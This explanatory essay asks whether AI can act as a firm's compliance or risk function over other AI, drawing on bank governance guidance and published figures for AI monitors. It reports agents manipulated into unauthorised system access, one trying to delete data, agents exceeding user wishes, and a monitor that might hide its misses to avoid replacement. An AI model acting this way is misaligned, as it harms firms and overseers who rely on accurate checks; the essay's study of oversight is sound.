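# Whether AI Can Serve as the Control Function over Other AI, and Who Supervises the Supervisor

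## What a control function does and three ways to automate it

A control function is a unit inside a firm that checks the firm's business and takes no part in running it. The usual ones are risk management, compliance and internal audit, and financial supervisors expect a bank to have all three. Firms now leave many decisions and much of their correspondence to AI models and to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Firms also increasingly use other AI systems to check the results. The compliance department might use such a system as a tool, or the system might replace the department. People disagree about how far a firm can move from the first arrangement towards the second, and about who would then supervise the supervising system. Most of the law and practice comes from finance, where control functions are regulated.

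### The three lines in one firm

At a consumer lender, the credit department decides who gets a loan, and the customer service department answers borrowers' questions. Both use AI for much of the work. These departments are the first line, meaning they take the risks and have to manage what goes wrong. If an agent quotes a borrower the wrong interest rate, customer service is responsible for the error, no matter who finds it.

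Risk management and compliance form the second line. Risk managers work out how much the lender could lose, propose limits to the board and watch whether the departments keep within them. Compliance officers check decisions and letters against consumer law and the lender's policies. Internal audit, the third line, examines the other two. An auditor cares more about whether the compliance department has a working method for finding incorrect letters than about whether a particular letter was correct.

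The standard account of this division for banks is *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. Each country's authorities apply it as they see fit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a version for all kinds of organisations, which it reissued in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure did not change.

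The Basel Committee defines control functions by a responsibility "independent from management" and counts risk management and compliance among them. Until it changed its wording in July 2026, the IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge are part of how managers reach decisions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since the Committee mainly wants risk managers kept separate from the units that earn the money, while the IIA reserved full independence for auditors. The IIA's reasoning is still relevant to automated checks. A system that checks every loan decision and can stop any of them takes part in running the business, whichever department owns it, so someone outside that department has to audit it.

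### Five marks of a control function

The Basel Committee asks many things of these units, and most of them come down to five.

A control function needs to be independent of what it checks. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the risk function stays out of revenue generation, and the business lines it watches have no say over its pay. The chief risk officer should hold no other executive post, and risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. These rules guard against pressure, because an officer whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has a reason to overlook problems. An AI system receives no bonus, but if the credit department chooses, configures or pays for it, the department can still influence its checks.

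A control function also needs access to information. If it sees only what the business chooses to show it, it can reach wrong conclusions even when nobody lies to it. The Committee wants internal auditors to have full and unconditional access to the bank's records and data, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies.

Risk staff also need to be competent. They should know the bank's markets and products as well as risk management techniques, and be able and willing to challenge the business. The chief risk officer must also explain risks to the board in terms its members can follow.

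The fourth mark is authority to stop something or escalate it. The risk function can challenge decisions and in some cases direct the business to reduce a risk. If the bank accepts a risk beyond its limits, the function reports this to the board, and its head can meet the board without executives present. Some chief risk officers sit on the committee that approves large loans, and the Committee reports that some banks give them a veto there but no power to approve. Someone who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticise it a year later. Likewise, an automated check that can only block a loan has less of a stake in the outcome than one whose approval sends the loan through.

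Finally, a person called the function holder answers for the unit to the board and the regulator, and can be dismissed by the board. This is the chief risk officer, the head of compliance or the chief audit executive. Under the Committee's scheme, a board may delegate some of its tasks but none of its responsibilities. In many countries, the law also places duties on function holders personally.

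A firm can give software access, competence and the power to block, at least in part. The software's independence depends on who builds it and who can change its settings. It is much less clear what it would mean for software to be accountable for anything.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the terms "control" and "oversight", and found that many leave the difference undefined or treat the two as synonyms. They propose distinguishing them by timing and level. Control happens before or during the act, at the level of operations, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the act, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. They call the two together "supervision".

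At the lender, a software rule that stops any agent from offering a rate below a fixed floor is a control. A compliance officer who reads a sample of last week's letters is doing oversight, and so is the board committee that decides which subjects the agents may discuss with borrowers. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm must work through some control. An alarm that reports unusual behaviour can prevent harm only if the person who receives it can step in.

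In this vocabulary, most of what a control function does is oversight. Its staff set policy, test whether the firm's controls work, and report what they find. Many of the controls themselves belong to the first line. An AI system that blocks faulty letters is therefore a control, not a control function, however well it works. Whether AI could also do the work of a control function is a separate and harder question, because that work includes deciding what counts as a fault, judging whether the blocking works, and telling the board when it does not.

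Speed and reversibility limit the choice between the two. Some systems, such as the fuel injection in a car, act too fast for a person to intervene, so Manheim and Homewood note that engineers have to build the limits in beforehand. Other mistakes can be corrected later, and a bank catches some frauds as they happen and reverses others afterwards. The lender can correct a misquoted rate with a second letter, but a borrower it wrongly refused may have gone to a loan shark by the time anyone looks at the file.

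The line also depends on where a firm draws the boundary of a system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human inspectors at the end. The same machines and inspectors can be described as two systems, a factory and a separate inspection that oversees it, or as a single system with people inside its loop. They consider this choice a management decision, but one with practical consequences.

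The lender still needs someone to check the checking software, whether it treats that software and the agent as one product or two. If they are one product, the checking software is part of what needs supervision, and nothing yet supervises the whole. If they are two, the checking software supervises the agent but has no supervisor itself. The regress argument starts from this second case. If every system needs a supervisor, then so does each supervisor, without end.

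### A monitor and its two error rates

A monitor is a person or system that examines an AI system's behaviour and passes, flags or blocks it. The AI system it examines is called the supervised system. A compliance officer who reads the agents' letters is a monitor, and so is a language model instructed to check every letter for misquoted rates before it goes out.

Monitors make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of real faults that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of faultless cases that it flags. When faults are rare, faultless cases far outnumber faulty ones, so even a low false alarm rate can mean a great many false alarms. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because it could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

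The following numbers for the lender are invented, as is the lender. They are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real firm.

- The lender's models and agents make 200,000 decisions and customer messages a day.
- One in 1,000 of these is faulty, which makes 200 a day. A fault might be a refusal on the wrong grounds or a letter with the wrong rate in it.
- One automated monitor examines all 200,000. It catches 90% of the faults, so its miss rate is 10%.
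- It wrongly flags 1% of the faultless cases, which is its false alarm rate.

The figure of 200 faults is an assumption of this example. A real lender would not know the number, and to find it would need a way to determine the right answer without relying on the monitor.

### Three degrees of automation

Suppose the lender's compliance department adopts this monitor. People who say that AI can "do compliance" may mean any of three arrangements, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

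In the mildest of the three ways, AI is a tool of a human control function. Compliance officers choose and judge the cases, and the software searches, sorts and drafts for them. Banks have long used statistical risk models in roughly this way. The Basel Committee accepts such models only if they add to qualitative analysis rather than replace it, and it holds a bank responsible for assessing its own risks even if it bought the model from someone else.

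In the middle arrangement, AI does the monitoring and a human heads the function. The monitor assesses all 200,000 cases, and no person looks at most of them. Whether this works depends on what the head does. Where that role is substantial, the head of compliance decides what counts as a fault and how strict the monitor should be. Her staff test it on cases whose right answers they have established by other means, and they read some of the cases it passed as well as cases it flagged. She can overrule it or switch it off, and she tells the board how often it is wrong.

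A thin version has the same organisation chart, but the head receives a summary produced by the monitor, has no other source of information, and signs it. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems in which people are present to tick a box and were never meant by the designers to exercise judgement. In their view, saying that there is a human in the loop therefore does not show that anyone is supervising. It is more useful to ask what the head of compliance would notice, and how soon, if the monitor's miss rate doubled. In the thin version, the head may well notice nothing until borrowers complain.

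Adding more signatures does not obviously help. Manheim and Homewood point out that human reviewers overlook mistakes either because they are fallible or because they do not understand the system well enough to recognise that type of failure. Further review can reduce the first problem but not the second, so adding managers who cannot tell a good monitor from a bad one helps little.

In the most automated version, AI performs the whole control function, and no person inside it makes decisions or is accountable for them. Software sets the standard, examines the cases, chooses what to escalate and reports to the board. The lender would still have human directors and an outside regulator, but only software would stand between them and the agents. A firm could try this in one line or in several. For example, it could automate compliance and keep human auditors, who would judge whether the automated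 department works.

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, argued instead that regulators should add to the three lines by making named managers responsible for a financial firm's AI, in some cases with the help of an independent review committee. Their main reason was that if nobody understands why a system did what it did (the "black box" problem), nobody can be held to account for it. Their proposal is compatible with AI as a tool and with the thick version of the middle arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with a control function that has no people in it.

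The serious dispute is about AI as the function and about the thin versions of AI under a human head. Evidence that a monitor reads letters well, and reads more of them than any department could, supports using it as a monitor but leaves open whether it could serve as the department. The objection that software cannot answer to a regulator counts against AI as the function but not against a search tool. The thin versions belong in the dispute because a firm can end up with one without choosing it. If the lender starts with a head of compliance who tests the monitor every week, then cuts her staff because the monitor seems to be doing well, the lender may after a few years have an automated function that a person heads in name only.

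## The case for letting AI monitor AI

The case for automated monitoring rests on three premises: AI systems are too fast and too numerous for people to review everything they do, reviewing single outputs by hand prevents little harm, and AI monitors detect faults well enough for firms to rely on them. If all three are true, firms should automate the monitoring.

Each premise holds for only some systems. The conclusion concerns only who examines the cases.

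### What full review would cost

Suppose a compliance officer needs three minutes to check each of the invented lender's 200,000 daily decisions and messages. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours a day. If each person reads for eight hours, the lender would need 1,250 reviewers, plus managers and cover for holidays. At that cost, it would have little reason to use AI instead of people to write the letters.

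The automated monitor examines all 200,000 cases and catches 180 of the 200 faults, while the other 20 reach borrowers. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 199,800 faultless cases, or 1,998, so the compliance department receives 2,178 alerts a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 109 hours, which is work for about 14 reviewers.

Comparing 14 reviewers with 1,250 slightly overstates the monitor's benefit, because a lender without a monitor would have reviewed a sample of cases rather than hire 1,250 people. Fourteen people who each check 160 cases a day can review 2,240, and if they pick the cases at random, they can expect to find about two faults.

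| Arrangement | Cases people read each day | Reviewers | Faults found each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 200,000 | 1,250 | 200 |
| People read a random sample | 2,240 | 14 | about 2 |
| People read what the monitor flags | 2,178 | 14 | 180 |

The last column overstates the results for all three arrangements because it assumes that a reviewer who opens a faulty case always recognises the fault. Even so, the gap between 2 and 180 is the strongest argument for automated monitoring. The same 14 people find about 80 times as many faults when the monitor flags cases for them to review.

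The monitor cuts the reading by a factor of about 92 however large the business grows, so the lender still needs more reviewers as it handles more cases. If its agents handle a hundred times as many cases, the alerts alone will need about 1,360 reviewers, roughly as many as the lender would need today without a monitor. With a worse monitor, it would reach that number sooner. A false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% would produce 10,170 alerts a day at the lender's present size, and reading them would take 64 people. As it grows, the lender will eventually need a more precise monitor or a second one to filter the alerts before staff read them, and the second monitor will need checking too.

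### Where people can still keep up

The volume of AI output varies by use, and in some uses it is small enough for people to review. The consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large insurer whose sales staff send its underwriters about 4,000 enquiries a month. (The Board, or FSB, coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them.) Underwriters used to take one to three days to reply with a preliminary assessment. An AI system now drafts one in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. If each review took three minutes, the team would spend 200 hours a month on them, a little more than one full-time job, so it would not need an automated monitor to keep up.

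The same insurer's developers used AI to write six million lines of code in 2025, which is much more material to review. So one firm can have some uses of AI where people can easily review all the output and others where they can't. The general claim that people cannot keep up is wrong about the first kind.

Human review can be too slow even where the volume is small. A borrower who asks a question in a chat window expects an answer in seconds, so a lender cannot hold every reply for approval. With agents, the damage may also come before the final output. The FSB's draft points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news report on the final version, describes a life insurer whose tests found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems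 without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who reads only the finished work would be too late to prevent a deletion like that.

Reading the steps as well as the results also makes review much more expensive. If a full record takes half an hour to read instead of three minutes, the lender would need 12,500 reviewers instead of 1,250.

### What the authorities say

The FSB's June draft accepts much of this. It says that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows, and that detecting an agent's errors may in some cases require another AI agent or some other form of AI. The Asian Banker covered the draft under the headline *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

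The headline goes somewhat further than the draft. Both remarks come from a list of the risks of agents, where the FSB worries that agents will depart from what the firm intended without staff noticing in time. A firm can respond by automating the monitoring, but it can also use fewer agents or let them do less. Many of the draft's own suggestions limit what agents can do. Firms can prohibit certain actions, require human approval for risky ones, require two approvals for payments above a set value, and keep agents away from payment systems unless a person carries out the transaction. The argument from scale usually treats the volume of AI activity as given, even though the firm chose it.

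Financial firms will probably keep choosing to use more AI. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, wrote in its reply to the draft that generative and agentic AI were further expanding its members' uses of AI (GFMA, 2026). Competition may leave an individual lender with less choice than it formally has.

The draft describes a range of arrangements for human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision. The FSB thinks this can suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. With a "human on the loop", a person steps in periodically or when needed, for example when a chatbot's customer becomes frustrated. With "AI in the loop", AI helps people monitor, for instance by raising alerts that people then answer. The FSB expects this to become warranted as firms use AI in more places. The lender with its 14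 reviewers is an example.

The draft goes further for agents, saying that monitoring may need to be continuous or performed by AI. It adds that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the active monitoring. That permits the middle arrangement, in which AI does the monitoring under a human head, but it does not support a control function without people.

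In its final report, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. As DIGIT notes, the 12 practices remain voluntary and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

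Triggers are affordable if firms keep them narrow. Suppose the lender sends routine letters once the monitor clears them, but holds 1% of all cases, such as large loans and changes to a repayment plan, until a person approves them. That person-approved share would be 2,000 cases a day and require about 13 more reviewers. A trigger that caught 20% of cases would require 250. So the lender has to rank its cases by risk before anyone examines them closely, and a mistake in the ranking will be hard to spot afterwards.

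The FSB also dropped a suggestion from the June draft that firms adapt their staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It replaced this, The Express Tribune reports, with a warning that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. JPMorgan Chase had objected to the phrase "synthetic employees" in its reply, and wanted firms to focus on being able to tell who approved, configured or supervised an agent, and what the agent did. The change matters for control functions because someone who thinks of an agent as an employee can easily come to think of a monitoring agent as a compliance officer who shares responsibility.

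In Britain, firms have been making the argument from scale to their regulator. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest international banks and one with insurers. Several participants said their current way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems multiplied. Validation has traditionally meant understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and they no longer thought this tenable or fully effective for the more complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. They also said that agents call the idea of a human in the loop into question.

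These people know the work, but they also have a stake in the conclusion. The Bank of England heard that cautious second-line risk functions may be delaying the use of AI, and participants disagreed about whether that much caution was right. A firm that finds its risk managers slow has a reason to like arguments for faster review, whether or not those arguments are good.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar discussion among people from finance, technology and universities, who meet under the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The views are the members' own and are not policy. Some expected the human in the loop to come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office to markets. One member thought errors might become hard to detect from a system's outputs, so firms would have to monitor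 its individual components in real time. Members also doubted the kill switch, a common answer to systems that act too fast, because shutting down a system that payments depend on would stop the payments too.

In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks. It commended the FSB for observing that not adopting AI can itself be risky, for example in watching for fraud and financial crime. The Institute of International Finance, which represents financial firms, welcomed the same point in its own *Response to Consultation* and wanted the final report to say more about defensive uses of AI. Since a critic of the banks and a lobby for them agree that some monitoring is better with AI than without, they are probably right, at least about fraud. But Better Markets qualified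 its praise by calling the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", and a monitor that serves one lender well can still be a problem if every lender buys the same one.

### Reading outputs one at a time

Regulators have also begun to doubt that human review of individual outputs does much good, even where a firm can afford it. The Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consider such review an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead. The FSB lists as a common misconception about AI the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight.

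A reviewer can fail to protect anyone for several reasons, and they have different consequences for automation.

The reviewer may not be paying attention, and figures from software development are often cited as evidence of this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In a 2026 engineering post about a mode that removes most of these requests, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of them and said that people pay less and less attention to what they approve. That may well be true, but the approval rate does not prove it. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only harmful actions approves 99.9%. Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them actions they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. The FSB's draft suggests that firms look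 into cases where staff consistently approve what an agent recommends. This is a sensible place to start, but consistent approval does not prove inattention either.

Even a careful reviewer may also be unable to spot an error. A letter that quotes 7.9% looks just like one that quotes 8.9%, and only someone who checks the borrower's file will know which is right. An automated monitor with access to the file has an advantage because it can check the number every time, while a human reviewer may get bored. An ordinary program that compares two fields in a database could do the same, and a lender should probably use one where it can.

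Finally, a fault may appear only when outputs are compared. Suppose the lender refuses 12% of applicants from one town and 8% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, and each refusal letter gives a true and lawful-looking reason. A reviewer could read every letter and find nothing wrong. This is a good objection to reading outputs by hand, but it applies equally to an AI monitor that reads them one at a time. The remedy is to analyse the decisions together, which an analyst with a spreadsheet can do nearly as easily for 200,000 cases as for 200.

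So the premise that hand review protects little is sound for routine bulk approvals, but it helps the case for automation less than supporters might hope. The regulators in the Risk.net article conclude from it instead that a named person should answer for the process. The premise also doesn't hold for all hand review. When a borrower appeals against a refusal, an officer who reads the file can protect that borrower very well, given time, information and the power to reverse the decision. The FSB's draft lists this kind of appeal among its forms of oversight. It also asks that human overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and a clerk with three minutes and a daily quota has very little of any of these.

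### How well monitors do in use

Whether AI monitors detect faults well enough is a question of fact, and AI developers have published some of the few figures from monitors in daily use. Anthropic's 2026 post reports figures for the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The classifier is a language model that sees the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. A quick check lets most actions through, and the classifier reasons at length only about the rest.

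Anthropic tested the classifier itself. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go. The 17% is the more relevant miss rate because those actions were real, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

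Whether a miss rate of one in six is good enough depends on whether the monitor replaces nothing, tired people or attentive people. That rate would be alarming in a last line of defence, but it is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise have switched off permission requests altogether. The monitor may be worse than a user who reads every request closely, though nobody can tell without a miss rate for careful users on the same actions.

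OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, describes a different design. One of the company's strongest models reads the reasoning and actions of the coding agents its staff use, usually within half an hour of a session ending, and passes suspicious sessions to people. It had covered tens of millions of sessions by the time of publication. In Manheim and Homewood's terms this is oversight, because it happens after the act, while Anthropic's classifier is a control. A monitor that works afterwards has time to consider the whole session, but it cannot prevent damage done during that session, such as the deletion of a file.

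Coverage on that scale supports the argument about volume, since no team of people could have read those sessions. It is much weaker evidence of the monitor's accuracy. People can check the sessions the monitor flagged and count the false alarms, but the faults it missed are among the millions of sessions it passed, and the number of alerts gives no information about them. A week with few alerts may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor stopped detecting faults.

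Finance also offers some reason to think AI monitors can be good. The FSB's draft says AI can detect cyberattacks faster than human analysts while reducing false alarms, and describes firms of many sizes using AI to watch for unusual behaviour on their networks. It gives no error rates for these systems. Fraud and intrusion also suit monitoring because a monitor's mistakes often come to light. When a customer complains about a payment she never made, the bank learns that its monitor missed a fraud. But a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan for a plausible reason may never find out.

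A firm cannot know a monitor's miss rate without ground truth, meaning correct answers established without relying on the monitor. According to the FSB's draft, this is harder with newer systems. Generative AI can produce many acceptable outputs for one request, so assessing it takes more human judgement and is harder to automate. For agents, the assessor has to judge whether the steps were appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal, which the FSB calls a live area of research. In some cases there is no ground truth, and firms bring in experts to judge. The FSB is discussing the assessment of AI systems in general, but an automated monitor makes this kind of assessment itself, and someone then has to check its work.

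The draft does include an example of a large international bank that tested a model before relying on it. The bank developed a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing model, which used no AI. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, including on stability, and its training data turned out not to represent the data it would handle in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. It could do this because the old model was still running and provided a comparison, which a lender that has dismissed its reviewers no longer has.

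### The same judgement 200,000 times a day

People usually judge a model by how often it answers correctly on one try. A monitor makes almost the same judgement all day, so its consistency matters too. Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, measured both with *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

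Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will get five in a row right only 86% of the time. The test also uses images, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a monitor that reads only letters may do better. The lesson for the lender is that a good average can hide very different patterns of error.

The monitor's 10% miss rate could mean that it misses any given fault one time in ten, more or less by chance, or that it catches nine kinds of fault every time and never catches the tenth. In both cases it misses 20 faults on an average day, so a test that reports only the average cannot distinguish them.

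When an agent repeats the same error, a monitor that misses some cases at random does much less harm than one with a consistent blind spot. Suppose an agent misreads the terms of a new loan and states the wrong rate in 40 letters. A monitor that misses about one error in ten at random will flag about 36 of them, and once a reviewer has seen two or three, the compliance department can find the cause and correct all 40. A monitor with a blind spot for this error will pass every letter until a borrower complains.

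With one-off faults, chance errors matter more, and the lender can reduce them by running the monitor twice and reviewing every case that either run flags. If the errors are independent, the two runs together miss only 1% of faults, or two a day. They also raise about twice as many false alarms, so the lender has 4,174 alerts and needs 26 reviewers instead of 14. If the monitor has a blind spot, the second run catches no more of the faults in it. Before paying for a second run, the lender would need to find out which kind of error it has by checking whether the monitor gives the same verdict when it sees the same letter again.

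Twelve hundred human reviewers would make many mistakes, but not all the same ones, and occasionally one of them would mention something odd to a colleague. A single AI model reviewing the firm's entire output is likely to handle similar cases the same way, so it can repeat one mistake across all of them.

### Replacing people or adding to them

Meta has tried something close to replacement. It reviews product changes for risks to privacy and users' safety before making them, which is the work of a second line. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of the risks and what to do about them. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. In October 2025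 it cut jobs in its risk organisation and said that automation had reduced the need for them.

Like the FSB's triggers, the plan leaves routine cases to machines and sends the rest to people, so its effectiveness depends on sorting them correctly. If the product team's own answers to the questionnaire determine whether a person reviews the change, the first line has some control over its own supervision, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to describe its project as routine. The job cuts show that Meta was willing to rely on the system, but not how many risks the system missed.

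The case for replacing the lender's 14 reviewers depends on what would happen to the alerts without them. The monitor could block everything it flags, but it would then stop 1,998 faultless letters and decisions every working day, about half a million a year, to stop 180 faulty ones a day. Alternatively, the agent could redraft whatever the monitor flags and submit it again. That might work quite well for letters, since rewriting a correct letter does little harm and a second draft may remove a misquoted rate. It would work poorly for loan refusals, because the agent could improve the wording of a wrong decision without changing the decision. A lender could therefore plausibly automate the handling of some alerts from start to finish, but it would need to know which ones.

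The monitor misses 20 faults a day among the 197,822 cases it passes, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who reads 160 randomly chosen passed cases a day will find a missed fault about once every 62 working days, roughly once a quarter. If the miss rate doubled, she would find one about every 31 days, and it would take her a long time to be sure that anything had changed. Random reading is therefore a slow way to check a good monitor, and the lender will want faster tests. But a manager cutting costs would remove her job first, because she appears to produce only four results a year, and without her or some substitute the lender would not know whether the monitor still works.

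The argument from scale therefore supports adding AI to a control function much more than removing people from it. The lender had a small team that read samples, not 1,250 reviewers to replace, and the monitor now examines nearly 198,000 cases a day that nobody would have read. If the team moves entirely to alerts, the lender will find far more faults than before but lose its only independent check on the cases the monitor doesn't flag. Keeping two or three people on samples and tests would cost little compared with the 1,236 salaries supposedly saved.

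Some of the remaining work is deciding which errors to accept, and better detection would not remove it. Suppose a supplier offers the lender a different monitor, with the error rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier on real actions. (A monitor of loan letters would have its own rates, so this is only for comparison.) It would miss 34 faults a day instead of 20, but raise only 965 alerts, enough for about six reviewers instead of 14. The lender would save eight salaries, and 14 more borrowers a day would receive a wrong rate or a wrong refusal. The credit department would probably like the new monitor, because it interrupts the business less. Software can calculate the better choice once someone has told it how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a delayed loan, but that comparison is a judgement about how much harm to borrowers the lender will accept.

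## Whether an AI system can hold the function in law and in judgement

The lender's head of compliance and its board should decide how many wrong refusals to accept. In 2020, Zetzsche and colleagues asked whether an AI could hold a post such as head of compliance. EU rules call people in such posts key function holders, meaning people outside the board who have significant influence over a firm's direction. The paper concluded that an AI might handle routine board work and procedural monitoring, but would make a poor compliance officer. Its arguments concern the wording of rules, the effect of punishments and the need for people when something unforeseen happens. At the time, the researchers knew of no software that could monitor the conduct of a self-learning AI. AI developers now use such software every day, so the arguments need testing again.

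### Vague terms

Financial rules often use words such as "fair", "adequate" and "reasonable". According to Zetzsche and colleagues, lawmakers leave rules incomplete on purpose so that they still work when circumstances change. The meaning of these words depends on context, and nobody can reduce them to a yes-or-no test. Zetzsche and colleagues therefore predicted that an AI compliance officer would monitor inaccurately, misreport widely and misprice risks.

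This was a reasonable criticism of software that follows fixed rules. It fits language models badly because they apply vague terms without a definition, much as people do. Anthropic's classifier applies a vague standard when it judges whether an agent's action goes beyond what the user wanted. Its error rates may be too high for some purposes, but Anthropic could measure them.

The monitor has no miss rate for unfairness until someone decides which letters count as unfair. Suppose the lender must treat borrowers in arrears fairly, and its agents write to 2,000 of them a day. On a strict reading of "fairly", each letter has to mention that the borrower can ask for a payment break. On a lenient reading, the agent only has to answer honestly if the borrower asks. The monitor might flag 600 letters a day under the strict reading and 150 under the lenient one. It could apply both readings almost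 perfectly, and the difference of 450 letters would then come from the choice of reading rather than from the monitor's mistakes.

The model could recommend a reading, and its memo might well be better than the compliance officer's. But the lender also needs someone with the authority to impose the reading on a credit department that dislikes it, and to stand by it if the regulator objects. A court can overrule the head of compliance, but until it does, her reading binds the firm's departments because the firm has given her that power. The board could order everyone to follow the model's reading instead, but then the board has made the decision, and it shares control with whoever can edit the model's instructions. Adding one sentence to those instructions could move all 2,000 letters from the strict reading to the lenient one. What remains of the argument from vagueness concerns who may make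 such an edit.

### Fines and disqualification

Regulators discipline people by withholding their pay, naming them publicly, fining them and barring them from the industry. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that none of this means much to an AI unless someone has programmed it with a desire to survive. Such a desire would be bad in a monitor, because it could be replaced if it admitted to missing faults.

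Disqualification removes people who have done the job badly and deters people from doing it badly in the first place. Removal works at least as well on software as on people, because a firm can withdraw a faulty monitor everywhere at once. Deterrence fails because a model has no career to lose, whereas an officer who could lose hers has a reason to run one more test before anything goes wrong. The model's training may still have made it careful.

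The threat of a penalty can fall on someone else, such as the firm. But a firm can treat fines as a business expense. A lender would switch to a monitor that misses more faults if the switch saved more in reviewers' salaries than the lender expected to pay in extra fines. A manager who faces disqualification has more reason to object, because she cannot pass that penalty on to the firm. Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a British parliamentary committee seems to have heard that fear of personal liability may be holding back the use of AI in some areas.

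Zetzsche and colleagues saw another problem with punishing people for what an AI does. A supervisor usually has to show negligence or ill intent, which is difficult when even the supervisor cannot establish how the system works or what its limits are. An executive can do little more than select the AI as well as she can, and if she has done that, punishing her is unfair and will not prevent much. Personal sanctions therefore require that the person had a real choice and enough information to make it. A head of compliance who signs a summary written by the monitor could not have prevented the failure, even though she is easy to punish.

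### A human majority

Zetzsche and colleagues could imagine an AI on the board of a securitisation vehicle, a company that does little except hold loans and pass the payments on to investors. They wanted people to remain a majority of the board so that the company could carry on when a problem exceeded the AI's programming. Models in 2026 handle unforeseen problems much better than those of 2020, which weakens this reason for a human majority.

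A board with a human majority can still pass a motion that most of its human members oppose. On a board of three people and two AIs, if the people split two to one, the AIs can side with the one and win the vote. The board could also require a majority of its human members for every motion. The AIs could then block a decision but not force one through. A control function usually has one head and takes no votes, so the idea is of limited use there.

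### Doing the task, deciding and answering

Holding the control function involves three jobs, which a firm can give to different holders. The first is carrying out tasks, such as reading 200,000 letters and decisions. The second is deciding what counts as fair, how strict the monitor should be and whether to keep using it. The third is answering for the function, which means explaining those choices to the board and the regulator and bearing the consequences if they were bad.

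An AI can do the task, and it can also decide, at least in the sense that its output is final if nobody intervenes. It cannot be held accountable for the function, even though a language model will readily generate an explanation of why it approved a letter. A regulator may ask a head of compliance what she knew in March and why she did nothing until June, and can then compare her replies with her emails and penalise her if she lied. The questioning is useful because the same person knew the facts, made the choice and has something to lose.

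### Companies without human directors

Some lawyers think a company can do without such a person. Armour and Eidenmueller (2019), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, predicted "self-driving subsidiaries", companies with one narrow purpose, run entirely by software. Their examples include securitisation vehicles and a company that owns a single self-driving taxi. They call the usual transparency and accountability arguments for requiring human directors weak, and point out that most legal systems already allow a company to act as the general partner of a partnership. They also expect competition to push out human decision-makers wherever algorithms perform better.

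Their scheme would instead make the company that uses the algorithm liable for the algorithm's unlawful acts, since the company chooses the software, benefits from it and can probably prevent harm at the lowest cost. They suggest strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance. An alternative is to make shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. Under either rule, a borrower who was given the wrong rate could claim compensation without finding out who was at fault, and she would probably prefer compensation to a compliance officer's dismissal.

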